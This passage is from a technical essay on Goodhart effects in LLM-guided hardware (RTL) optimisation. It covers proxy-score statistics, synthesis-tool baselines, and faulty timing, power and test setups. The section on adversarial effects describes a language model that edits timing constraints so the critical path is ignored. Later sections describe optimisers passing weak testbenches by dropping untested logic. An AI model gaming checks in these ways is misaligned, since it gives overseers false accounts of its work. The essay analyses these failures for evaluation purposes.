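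The formula assumes that the remainder averages zero and has the same spread at every score, but the remainder need not be normally distributed. A correlation that is high across different circuits, like the one in *MasterRTL*, can be much lower among versions of one circuit. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.95 over many circuits, and the versions of one circuit vary a fifth as much in score, the formula gives a correlation of 0.52 among those versions. The actual correlation could be higher, because versions of one circuit share some of their error, which would make the remainder vary less among them.

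### When more search makes the layout worse

In the normal model, a bigger budget always leads to a better layout on average. This stops being true if large errors are much more common than large layout gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger.

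If the layout gains stay normally distributed but the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 4 per cent, the probability of an error above 20 percentage points rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 620. A true gain of 20 per cent is still practically impossible, so a very high score nearly always comes from a large error.

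| Proxy gain | Average layout gain, normal errors | Average layout gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 14.4% | 0.9% |

With heavy-tailed errors, a candidate with an estimated improvement of 20 per cent is a worse choice than one with 10 per cent. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates might not reveal this, because the two error distributions have the same variance and give the same overall correlation of 0.6.

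*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens as the required score rises towards its maximum.

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
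| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum |

When gains and errors are independent and normally distributed, we get the benign outcome, though the shortfall still grows without limit. When gains are light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of them, we get the weak outcome. The average layout gain then returns to that of a random candidate, so the search is useless but not harmful.

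These definitions describe a limit that no circuit search reaches, since a design can't reduce its delay by more than 100 per cent, but they still indicate which way results move as scores rise. Layout gains probably have a light tail, because every function needs some minimum number of gates in series and some length of wire. The tail of the errors is harder to judge, because errors on single wires can be very large but partly cancel along a path. Faults in the measurement itself have no physical limit like the one on layout gains.

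For harm, the errors usually have to depend on the gains. Circuits have an obvious reason for such a dependence, since rewrites that save gates at the cost of longer wires score better and may have slower layouts. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal model to this case. If c is the covariance of V and E, the average layout gain at score X becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)+c}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)+2c}\;X$$

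If the gain has a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the error has one of 4 per cent, and their correlation is −0.5, then c is −6 and the factor drops from 0.36 to 0.23. With a correlation of −0.8, c is −9.6 and the factor is −0.10. The best of 100 candidates then has a proxy gain of 6.0 per cent, but its layout is 0.6 per cent slower than the baseline. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result excludes this reversal by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Under that assumption, a negative c cannot outweigh var(V), so the factor stays positive. The assumption is worth checking in a circuit search, and a sample of layouts is enough to estimate both variances.

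Their example of a strong effect combines an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is small. As the required score rises, the average value of the goal shrinks towards zero. It shrinks faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the reverse of what happens when the error is independent of the goal.

### Rare candidates that break the measurement

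Some errors are outright faults; for example, a rewrite might cause the timing program to skip the slowest path. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has such a fault, and that a faulty candidate scores better than every fault-free one but has a layout no faster than the baseline. A search of n independent candidates includes at least one faulty candidate with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. If it does, the average layout gain of the selected candidate is zero. Otherwise, the normal model applies.

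| Candidates scored | Chance of at least one faulty candidate | Average layout gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.1% |
| 3,200 | 96% | 0.3% |

The best budget in this example is about 150 candidates. A trial with 100 would probably find no fault, which might lead its operators to trust the score. A full run with 3,200 would then almost certainly return a faulty design. At the same fault rate, a search the size of RTLScout's, which covers up to 360 designs if each step produces one, would have a 30 per cent chance of including a faulty design.

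*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and concludes that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a limit. Chip designers are in an easier position because they can lay out the winning designs from several optimisation budgets and check whether the results have begun to worsen.

An optimiser that learns from its scores can find faults sooner than independent draws would. Suppose a fault requires two particular changes to the code, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a rewrite. Independent rewrites would take about 10,000 attempts on average to produce both. If the first change already improves the score a little, a search that keeps its best design needs about 100 attempts for the first change and 100 more for the second. Once a faulty design has the best score, the optimiser also bases later proposals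 on it. Learning gives no such advantage if the first change leaves the score unchanged. It also speeds up the search for real improvements in the same way.

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes the harm from selecting on a faulty score as an "overfitting tax" that rises with the number of candidates ranked. In an evolutionary search, that number is the total over all generations, so splitting 3,200 candidates into 32 rounds of 100 doesn't necessarily reduce the overfitting.

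### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These failures have different causes and need different fixes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. The hardware examples here are invented.

**Regressional** effects occur because the proxy measures the goal imperfectly, so selecting on it also selects for error. Among a hundred similar rewrites of a multiplier, the one with the best score tends to be one whose wire delays the tool underestimated. The normal model describes this kind of effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest kind to beat, since multiplying by k corrects the forecast.

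**Extremal** effects occur when the search leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. A wire-load table fitted to ordinary blocks might work well up to a fan-out of 20 but fail when the search produces a design in which one gate drives 400 others. No value of k estimated from ordinary designs corrects this. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply.

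**Causal** effects occur when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose small blocks in a company's archive are also fast, because having a simple job makes a block both small and fast. An optimiser that uses cell count as a proxy for speed might shrink an adder by replacing its fast carry network with a slow chain of one-bit units. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of programs trained to score a language model's answers, gives answer length as a similar example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.

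In **adversarial** effects, an agent manipulates the measure. A language model with permission to edit the timing constraints could set the timing program to ignore the critical path. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left these effects out of its predictions because the models it tested were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

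The boundaries between the four kinds are debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial kind is too broad and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The normal model supports the second objection, because its relation between score and layout gain holds at every score and the only error is believing that the two are equal. In circuit search, the adversarial kind also overlaps with the extremal one. A random search allowed to make the same edits could find the same timing exception without any intention to deceive, and the resulting design would be just as slow. The difference matters for prevention, since a capable model may find a new loophole after someone closes the first.

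### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could never make things worse. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

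where J is the expected total reward. In circuit terms, one pair of designs that changes order after layout is enough. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, about 30 per cent of all pairs do.

The paper's introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because raising the proxy score never lowers the true total. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of a score when their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing that remains. A timing estimate without wires would meet this standard only if differences in wire delay never outweighed the smallest difference in gate delay. The invented pair of designs whose order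 reversed after layout fails it, because their gate delays differ by 70 picoseconds and their wire delays by 120.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem covers sets of policies that can vary continuously, such as all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

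Their second, more encouraging theorem states that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

The theorem that applies to a circuit search depends on what the search adjusts. Choosing from a list of finished designs is a choice from a finite set, so some imperfect but safe score exists. One such score would sort the designs into a fast half and a slow half by routed delay, but building it would require the layouts that the search is meant to avoid. Training a language model on synthesis scores is closer to the first theorem, because training shifts the probabilities of all the designs the model might write. The average proxy gain and the average layout gain are both linear in those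 probabilities, so unless the two averages always move together, some shift improves the average score and makes the average layout slower.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies the case where the objective is right but the model of the world is wrong, which is closer to static timing analysis. It proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. For finite sets, it gives a counterexample showing that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward don't guarantee a safe imperfect model. Both papers concern programs that act step by step in a changing environment, so their theorems apply to circuits mainly by analogy.

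The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable proxy may cause no harm if the search never reaches the designs it ranks in the wrong order. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy with the best proxy score has a lower true reward than the reference. In a circuit search that uses the original code as the reference, the highest-scoring design would have to be slower after layout than the original code. With independent normal errors, the highest-scoring design is faster than the original on average, even though its proxy gain is nearly three times its layout gain.

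## Code improvements that disappear under a stronger synthesis tool

A published gain compares two circuits produced by a synthesis tool. The baseline can be a source of error too, although error is usually attributed only to the candidate. If the tool optimises the original code poorly, a rewrite can produce a gain by making the missed optimisations in the code itself. A stronger tool would have made them without the rewrite, so the gain can disappear at synthesis, before placement begins.

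### Redundant logic in the original code

*A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a small circuit that adds the inputs a and b and outputs twice the sum. The original version adds 0 and multiplies by 1 to make two copies of the sum, then adds the copies together. The improved version multiplies the sum by 2, which needs no gates because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits by one place.

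A tool that applies the rules x + 0 = x, x × 1 = x and x + x = 2x builds the same circuit from the original and improved code. A tool that doesn't apply the last rule uses a second adder for the original. According to Lu and colleagues, synthesis tools can easily remove artificial steps like these. They found that Design Compiler, Synopsys's commercial synthesis tool, tends to eliminate the differences between original and improved code, while Yosys often exaggerates them.

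The example comes from a benchmark released with RTLRewriter. Li and colleagues synthesised a circuit of the same name from that benchmark, using an open-source flow built around Yosys. The original circuit took up 61.7 square micrometres and RTLRewriter's version 48.2. The version from their own system, AutoPPA, took up 29.3, which is 53 per cent less than the original. They publish no Design Compiler result for this circuit, but if it is the same one as in the example, a stronger tool would probably have made much of that reduction by itself.

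Suppose a circuit needs N gates, and its original code describes R more that do nothing useful. If the tool removes a fraction q of the redundant gates, a rewrite that removes all of them by hand earns an area gain of

$$\frac{(1-q)R}{N+(1-q)R}$$

When N = 100 and R = 25, the gain is 20 per cent with a synthesis tool that removes none of the redundancy, 9 per cent with one that removes 60 per cent of it, and zero with one that removes all of it.

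Other rewrites make changes that synthesis normally doesn't. According to *Meta-RTL* (2026), which describes a system that revises its own search procedure, synthesis tools optimise within the structure that the code expresses rather than changing it. In *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, language models could either rewrite the code for a region of a processor or modify the synthesis algorithm for that region. For an adder, they rewrote the code as a carry-select adder, which prepares part of the sum for both possible carries and then picks one. This cut the logic from 65 levels to 45, while modifying the algorithm only cut it to 61. In a piece of control logic, modifying the algorithm cut 13 levels to 11, and rewriting the code gained nothing. Another rewrite spelt out a comparison bit by bit, but the synthesised circuit stayed the same.

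The level counts describe an abstract logic network, before the synthesis tool has chosen any cells. That tool was ABC, an open-source research program. A commercial tool may choose a faster adder by itself when the target clock period is short, so the carry-select gain might shrink there too.

### The RTLRewriter pairs under three settings

RTLRewriter, published in 2024, splits RTL code into sub-circuits and looks up suggestions in a hand-compiled knowledge base. A language model then writes new versions, and a tree search runs more trials on the branches that have scored well. The project released 54 pairs of original and human-improved code, and some code rewritten by language models. Later researchers adopted the pairs as a benchmark, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the RTLRewriter team never presented them as a standard one.

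Lu and colleagues could synthesise 43 of the 54 pairs. Most of the others failed because of Verilog errors. They ran both versions of each pair through Yosys and through two modes of Design Compiler, the standard *compile* and the stronger *compile_ultra*, which restructures logic more aggressively. They used a 45-nanometre cell library and, for Design Compiler, a 1-nanosecond clock period. They did the same with 12 designs rewritten by RTLRewriter's model and 13 rewritten by GPT-4.

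| Rewritten code compared with the original | Better | Trade-off | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-improved, 43 pairs** | | | | |
| Yosys | 24 | – | 13 | 6 |
| Design Compiler, standard mode | 16 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Design Compiler, stronger mode | 13 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| **RTLRewriter's model, 12 designs** | | | | |
| Yosys | 8 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Design Compiler, standard mode | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
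| Design Compiler, stronger mode | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **GPT-4, 13 designs** | | | | |
| Yosys | 6 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Design Compiler, standard mode | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Design Compiler, stronger mode | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The human-improved code won in 56 per cent of the pairs under Yosys, 37 per cent under the standard mode and 30 per cent under the stronger mode. For the 12 pairs that appear in RTLRewriter's own paper, the wins fell from 11 to 5 to 4. (The text of the study gives 12 as the total for GPT-4 as well, but the counts in its table add up to 13.)

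The drop from Yosys to Design Compiler is due partly to the stronger tool and partly to a change in metrics. Lu and colleagues compared only cell counts under Yosys, but power, slack and area under Design Compiler. A rewrite that saves cells but uses more power therefore counts as an improvement in the Yosys row and as a trade-off in the other two rows.

For the human-improved code, the stronger tool must account for much of the fall. Under Yosys, 24 rewrites reduced the cell count, but only 14 improved any measure under the stronger Design Compiler mode, counting the trade-off, so at least ten of the 24 improved nothing there. The number of pairs with identical results rose from 13 under the weaker Design Compiler mode to 21 under the stronger one, as one would expect if the stronger mode removes redundancy from the original code.

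The evidence that a stronger tool makes gains redundant comes mainly from code that people improved. RTLRewriter's model had 8 wins under Yosys, and 9 of its designs still improved on at least one measure under either mode of Design Compiler, so the fall from 8 wins to 3 could come entirely from counting power and timing as well. The same could be true of GPT-4, which had 6 wins under Yosys and 7 designs that improved on at least one measure under the stronger mode. For the models' code, the study mostly shows that gains on one measure came with losses on another.

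The samples are also small. Three wins out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

Li and colleagues checked 11 of RTLRewriter's public rewrites with the open-source flow SiliconCompiler and a different 45-nanometre kit. SiliconCompiler combines Yosys with the timing program OpenSTA. The rewrites reduced area by 12.9 per cent on average, but four gave no improvement, even though RTLRewriter's original tests also used Yosys for synthesis.

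Lu and colleagues also repeated the Design Compiler runs with a clock period of 0.1 nanoseconds, which is far too short for most of these circuits. The human-improved code won 15 pairs in the standard mode, down from 16, and 11 in the stronger mode, down from 13. For the 12 pairs from RTLRewriter's paper, wins in the stronger mode rose from 4 to 6. On this benchmark, changing the clock period made much less difference than the choice of tool and measures.

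### Pairs written to survive synthesis

Lu and colleagues conclude that the older benchmark contains too many artificial inefficiencies, and they offer a replacement, RTL-OPT. Hardware engineers wrote its 36 pairs of code samples. In each pair, the slower or larger version is valid code that misses an optimisation used in industry, such as narrower registers, shared arithmetic units or a better encoding for a controller's states. In one pair, the original multiplies by a value that depends on a selection input, while the improved version looks up the result in a small precomputed table. This change reduces area by 14 per cent and power by 12 per cent.

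| Engineers' version, 36 RTL-OPT pairs | Better | Trade-off | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 33 | – | 3 | 0 |
| Standard mode, 1 ns | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard mode, 0.1 ns | 23 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger mode, 1 ns | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger mode, 0.1 ns | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the stronger mode at 1 nanosecond, 35 of the 36 improvements survive, so some rewrites do things that Design Compiler doesn't do by itself. This doesn't show how often a rewrite from an automated search would survive, because the engineers who wrote these pairs were aiming for improvements that would.

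For the tight clock, the study's text gives 23 wins and 13 trade-offs, but its table gives 24 and 12 for the stronger mode. The text's figures match the table's row for the standard mode, so they may describe that mode instead.

The appendix, which lists every design, differs more. By its figures for area, power and slack in the stronger mode at 1 nanosecond, the engineers' version is better in about 31 pairs. Four are trade-offs, and the two versions of a multiplier have identical results. Under Yosys, seven of the improved versions have more cells than the originals, although the summary table lists none as worse. The broad result is the same on either count.

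With a 1-nanosecond clock, both versions meet timing in 30 of the 36 pairs, so the comparison depends only on area and power. With a 0.1-nanosecond clock, delay matters too, and many wins become trade-offs. For example, improving a 64-bit arithmetic unit in the standard mode reduced its area by 42 per cent, from 3,028 to 1,749 square micrometres. But the original missed the clock by 0.51 nanoseconds and the improved version by 0.74. Adding the clock period gives total delays of 0.61 and 0.84 nanoseconds, which makes the improved version 38 per cent slower. A benchmark with a relaxed clock therefore provides very little evidence about whether a rewrite makes a circuit faster.

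A stronger tool can also show a gain where a weaker one shows none. Yosys produced 29 cells for both versions of a ticket machine controller, but in Design Compiler's stronger mode the rewritten version was 45 per cent smaller. For a multiplexer, Yosys produced 8 cells for the original and 34 for the rewritten version, yet the rewritten version took 32 per cent less area under Design Compiler. A search guided by Yosys scores can therefore reject a good rewrite as well as keep a useless one.

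Lu and colleagues then had four language models, all old by the standards of late 2026, rewrite the originals and synthesised the results in the stronger mode at 1 nanosecond. DeepSeek R1 did best, improving on the original in 15 of 36 designs and on the engineers' version in 5. GPT-4o-mini improved 7. For the 64-bit arithmetic unit, the code from GPT-4o-mini and from Gemini 2.5 produced exactly the same cell count, area and power as the original. Either Design Compiler removed the differences or the models had changed very little.

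Lu and colleagues compared synthesis settings but routed none of the designs, so an improvement that survives the stronger mode could still be lost in the layout. They also compared fixed lists of code and didn't vary the number of candidates a search scored, so the study can't show whether the loss grows with the search budget.

### Heavier synthesis for the starting design

A fairer baseline gives the original code the same synthesis effort as the optimised code. Arnold and colleagues ran this comparison for RTLScout's 16-bit multiplier. RTLScout's last step is a gate-level optimisation that tries many random sequences of logic transformations and keeps the smallest network. The team also applied this step directly to the starting design, with the same total budget of 700 runs of 20 minutes each.

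| 16-bit floating-point multiplier, after synthesis | Best area | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 116 µm² | 1,530 ps |
| Starting design with a library of fast adders and multipliers | 109 µm² | 1,339 ps |
| Starting design with heavy gate-level optimisation | 89 µm² | 1,000 ps |
| Full system, including rewritten code | 77 µm² | 949 ps |

The full system cut the delay by 38 per cent, but heavy optimisation of the unchanged code alone cut it by 35 per cent. Compared with that stronger baseline, the full system's best delay is 5 per cent lower and its best area 13 per cent lower. Doubling the length of the gate-level runs reduced the area to 88 square micrometres but didn't change the delay, so more synthesis of this kind probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Arnold and colleagues conclude that rewriting and synthesis complement each other, and the figures support that. But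 the size of the gain from rewriting depends heavily on how thoroughly the original code is optimised.

RTLScout compares its final multipliers with someone else's designs, which Cadence's commercial synthesis program, Genus, had produced for the same ASAP7 research kit. RTLScout's multipliers were better throughout, but both the code and the synthesis tool differed between the two sides, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain Genus would have made by itself. Measuring that would require running both RTLScout's starting code and its final code through Genus.

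Better synthesis doesn't always account for most of the timing improvement. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* tests a system that improves only the synthesis algorithms. Over 16 designs, the system improved worst negative slack by 2 per cent on average, and several designs got worse. Dr. RTL, which rewrites only the code, improved slack by 52 per cent. Both used ABC, so we can't tell from this result how Dr. RTL's code would do under a commercial tool.

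The obvious remedy is to use full-effort synthesis inside the loop, but it takes longer. In *Mind the Delta*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) report that reduced-effort synthesis either changes the course of the optimisation or still takes most of the time that full effort does. Small edits to the code can also cause disproportionate changes in the synthesised result, which learned predictors failed to resolve. Their own method starts full synthesis runs in parallel and selects among them as they progress, because versions of one design tend to behave alike during synthesis. On 43 families of designs, it found the same winner as synthesising everything, with 45 per cent less work, though that winner is still only the best design after synthesis.

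### Which tools recent systems use

Most systems published in 2026 use the same synthesis tool to guide the search and to measure its success. If that tool leaves redundant logic in the original code, the final measurement contains the same error as the score that guided the search.

| System | What it changes | Tool that scores the search | Tool that judges the result | Routed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
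| RTLScout | RTL code and gate-level optimisation | Yosys, with OpenROAD for timing | The same | None |
| AutoPPA | RTL code | SiliconCompiler (Yosys and OpenSTA) | The same, plus an unnamed commercial tool for five circuits | None |
| Joint optimisation | RTL code and synthesis algorithms | ABC, with an unnamed commercial tool for the measurements | The same | None |
| SynAct | Synthesis commands | AltiSyn | The same | None |

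A paper can mention a "commercial tool" without having used it to build the circuits. In the joint optimisation row, ABC built the circuits and the commercial program only measured their timing, area and power, so it didn't remove any redundant gates that ABC left.

AutoPPA includes the best check with a different tool. Li and colleagues used a commercial tool to synthesise five larger circuits for a 12-nanometre and a 65-nanometre process, though they don't say whether the search for those circuits also used it. Rewriting the code reduced area by 18 to 19 per cent on average, so it can still save area when the synthesis tool is commercial. In a circuit with repeated subexpressions, the saving was 28 per cent in one process and 29 per cent in the other.

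But AutoPPA was optimising area in this test, and the average delay grew by 15 per cent at 12 nanometres and 12 per cent at 65 nanometres. A vending machine controller became 21 per cent smaller but 57 per cent slower at 12 nanometres. The measure a system leaves out matters as much as the synthesis tool. *ARES* (2026), which describes a system for making such searches more efficient, points out that some agents score only area and timing, ignoring power.

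*POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a population of rewritten designs, checks each new one's outputs against the original's, and then uses logic synthesis to measure its power, area and delay. Among designs that don't beat each other on all three measures, the program prefers the one with the lowest power. For every design in a 40-design version of RTL-OPT, it reached the lowest power of all the methods tested.

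Some of these gains are much larger than the engineers'. POET cut the power of the benchmark's adder by 50 per cent and its area by 40 per cent, whereas the engineers' version cut power by 5 per cent and area by 7 per cent in Design Compiler's stronger mode. POET may have found a much better adder, or the synthesis it used may have optimised the original less, leaving more for a rewrite to remove. Synthesising POET's adder and the original in that same stronger mode would show which explanation is right.

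*SynAct* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes the synthesis commands and leaves the code alone. Its language model reads the reports from AltiSyn, a commercial synthesis tool, and proposes ten commands at a time. The system tries them all, keeps the best safe one and repeats this five times. On 14 open-source designs, the average remaining timing violation was 27 per cent of its level after a default run. A code-rewriting system's gain over a default run could therefore be one that better commands would have achieved with the original code.

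How large that gain is depends on the clock. If T is the clock period and W the size of the original violation, the original critical path takes T + W, so removing a fraction f of the violation shortens the path by a fraction

$$f\,\frac{W}{T+W}$$

In SynAct's run on the arm9 processor, the clock period was 1,050 picoseconds and the timing violation fell from 20.85 to 3.70 picoseconds. Worst negative slack improved by 82 per cent, but the path became only 1.6 per cent faster. The joint optimisation experiments started from violations of about 40 per cent of the clock period, so their average improvement of 103 per cent in worst negative slack corresponds to paths that are about 30 per cent faster, almost twenty times the speed gain in the arm9 run.

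## Gains that come from how timing and correctness are measured

A rewrite can pass every test, beat the original under a strong synthesis tool and still be no faster if the setup that scores it is faulty. The script that runs a search reads a few numbers from the tools' output. If the script misses a slow path or records a missing delay as zero, the affected design gets an excellent score and the optimiser keeps it, whether or not anyone intended this.

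| Fault in the setup | What the report shows | What the circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| A slow path has no timing constraint | No violation | The path is as slow as before, or slower |
| A missing delay counts as zero | A nearly perfect score | Signals still take time to pass through the gates |
| Extra clock cycles cost nothing | A shorter critical path | The answer can arrive later than before |
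| The tests leave out some inputs | All tests passed, with fewer gates | Some outputs are wrong |
| The reference design is poor | A large percentage gain | It may work no better than an engineer's ordinary version |

### Paths without a constraint

To compute slack, a timing program needs the time by which a signal has to arrive. For a path to an output pin, the designer has to specify both the clock period and how much of it the outside circuit needs. In VLSIDA's *Reporting Timing*, a tutorial for OpenROAD, the clock period is 10 nanoseconds, the outside circuit gets 2, and the signal reaches the pin after 1.74, which leaves a slack of 6.26. Another printout for the same path gives a slack of 6.01 because it also subtracts 0.25 nanoseconds for clock uncertainty, although the signal takes just as long to reach the pin.

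Altera's *Report Unconstrained Paths Command* explains that without a constraint, the program can't compute slack, so it can't report whether the path meets timing. An engineer who asks for the path sees neither a violation nor a slack figure. *Debugging Unconstrained Paths in Tempus* (sakshin, 2026) lists the usual causes of unconstrained paths in Cadence's sign-off program, including missing constraints, a clock that doesn't reach the end of the path, and exceptions that make the program ignore a path.

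A change to the RTL code alone can produce some of these gains. Suppose an engineer has told the timing analysis program to ignore every path from registers whose names begin with "config", because those registers never change while the chip runs. If a rewrite happens to give that prefix to a register in the slow part of a multiplier, the program will ignore the slowest path. A rewrite can have the same effect if it clocks some registers from a signal made inside the circuit and the constraints don't define that clock.

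Total negative slack (TNS) doesn't distinguish a design that is fast enough from one with a slow path that the timing analysis ignores. AMD's *Setup Area (Max Delay Analysis)* (2022) defines TNS as zero when a design meets all its constraints, so both designs can score zero. AMD's sign-off guidance requires engineers to reduce the number of unconstrained internal endpoints to zero, but AMD's *No Clock and Unconstrained Internal Endpoints* (2025) warns that the constraints may still have the wrong values.

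Timing results for circuits without flip-flops are especially sensitive to how the tool is set up, because all the paths run from pin to pin. In a reply on Altera's forum, sstrell explains that the timing report works for such a path only once the inputs and outputs have constraints. OpenROAD's report command has an option for unconstrained paths. One line in a script can therefore determine whether a search uses a real delay for a plain adder.

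### Zero delay and zero power

Synthesis can also remove the path itself. If the outputs of a faulty rewrite never change, the synthesis tool replaces the logic with constants, which need no gates. *COEVO* (Ping, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that treats "logic optimized to zero cells" as a synthesis error and sends the design back to the language model for repair. A search without such a rule could record a circuit with no area and no delay unless the functional tests rejected it.

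Estimated power can also fall to almost nothing. A timing program estimates power from how often signals switch, using an assumed rate for the inputs. In VLSIDA's example, the estimate for the combinational logic (the gates between the flip-flops) is 322 microwatts at the default rate. If the inputs never change, it is 1.33 microwatts, 242 times less, and all of it is leakage. The estimate for the whole circuit only halves, because the flip-flops and the clock network still use power. For a circuit made entirely of combinational logic, the estimate would lose almost all of its power.

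Many searches score a design by multiplying its area, delay and power. The score is zero if any one of them is zero, however poor the other two are.

### Extra clock cycles

The delay after synthesis is the time needed for one clock cycle, but an answer can take several cycles to arrive. Suppose a multiplier needs 900 picoseconds for its logic and 100 for its registers, so it produces an answer in one cycle of 1,000 picoseconds. Splitting the logic evenly into two pipeline stages shortens the critical path by 45 per cent, to 550 picoseconds. The answer now takes two cycles, or 1,100 picoseconds, which is 10 per cent longer than before.

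The pipelined multiplier can still be a real improvement, because it can start a new multiplication every 550 picoseconds, which nearly doubles its output for a steady stream of numbers. It is worse for a calculation where each multiplication needs the previous result. Other rewrites also reduce output. For example, an adder that reuses a single one-bit unit for eight cycles has a very short critical path and few gates, but it finishes only one sum every eight cycles.

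*Pluto* (Abdelatty, Nouh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 114 hardware problems and criticises earlier benchmarks for assuming that a rewritten design takes as many cycles as the reference. A test that compares outputs cycle by cycle fails a correct pipelined design if its outputs arrive later than the reference's. Pluto's tests for clocked circuits avoid this error by accepting different latencies. However, its efficiency score covers only area, delay and power after synthesis, so a design is not penalised for taking more cycles.

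COEVO's score has the same gap. One of its standard prompts suggests adding pipeline stages to reduce delay, but it selects designs on correctness, area, delay and power. Whether a design that takes more cycles to produce its answer passes depends on how strictly each circuit's test checks output timing. Strict checks matter because language models are weak at handling behaviour over several cycles. *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis* (2025) found that LLM-based optimisers handled complex logic and data paths well but struggled with complex timing logic.

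### Logic that no test exercises

If a set of test inputs is the only check on correctness, an optimiser can remove any logic that those inputs don't need. *PRISM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that comes close to asking a language model to do this. The search accepts a rewrite if it gives the same outputs as the original when simulated on the supplied test. Its prompts tell the model to narrow internal signals where that is "provably safe under TB behavior" (TB means testbench), and to remove unreachable branches while keeping the test's outputs. But passing this simulation doesn't prove that the rewrite matches the original outside the test. If a counter has to reach 1,000 in use and the test runs for only 100 cycles, a 7-bit counter passes in place of a 10-bit one, saving three flip-flops but going wrong after 127.

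If a rewrite is wrong for a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all miss the error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Pluto's printed example shows how much a random test can miss. The circuit counts the trailing zeros in a 32-bit number, and the test compares two versions of it on random inputs for 200 cycles, starting from an input of zero. A rewrite that looked only at the lower 16 bits, and answered 32 if they were all zero, would have a 99.7 per cent chance of passing. It would give the right answer for zero and fail only when the lower half is all zeros and the upper half isn't, which happens for about one number in 65,536. Catching it with 95 per cent probability would take nearly 200,000 random inputs. Abdelatty and colleagues describe their tests as ensuring "full input space coverage", but this one covers at most about 200 of 4.3 billion possible inputs.

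Another printed example, a 32-bit arithmetic unit, contains a real difference of this kind. The original code keeps a 33-bit result internally and turns on its zero flag only if all 33 bits are zero. The engineers' improved versions check only the 32 output bits. If two unsigned numbers add up to exactly 2<sup>32</sup>, the output is zero in every version, but only the improved ones turn the flag on. This fits the written description of the unit better, so the improved versions are arguably right, but they aren't equivalent to the original. A test that adds random pairs of numbers would hit that sum only about once in four billion tries.

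Only exhaustive simulation, as in RTLScout's multiplier tests, or a formal equivalence check rules out such errors.

### Reference designs that leave room for improvement

Pluto also gives evidence of how good the usual reference designs are. Two widely used benchmarks, RTLLM and VerilogEval, supply a working design for each problem, and many papers measure gains against it. Pluto's engineers wrote three improved designs for each problem they took from these benchmarks, one each for area, delay and power.

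| Average improvement over the benchmark's own design, after synthesis | Area | Delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
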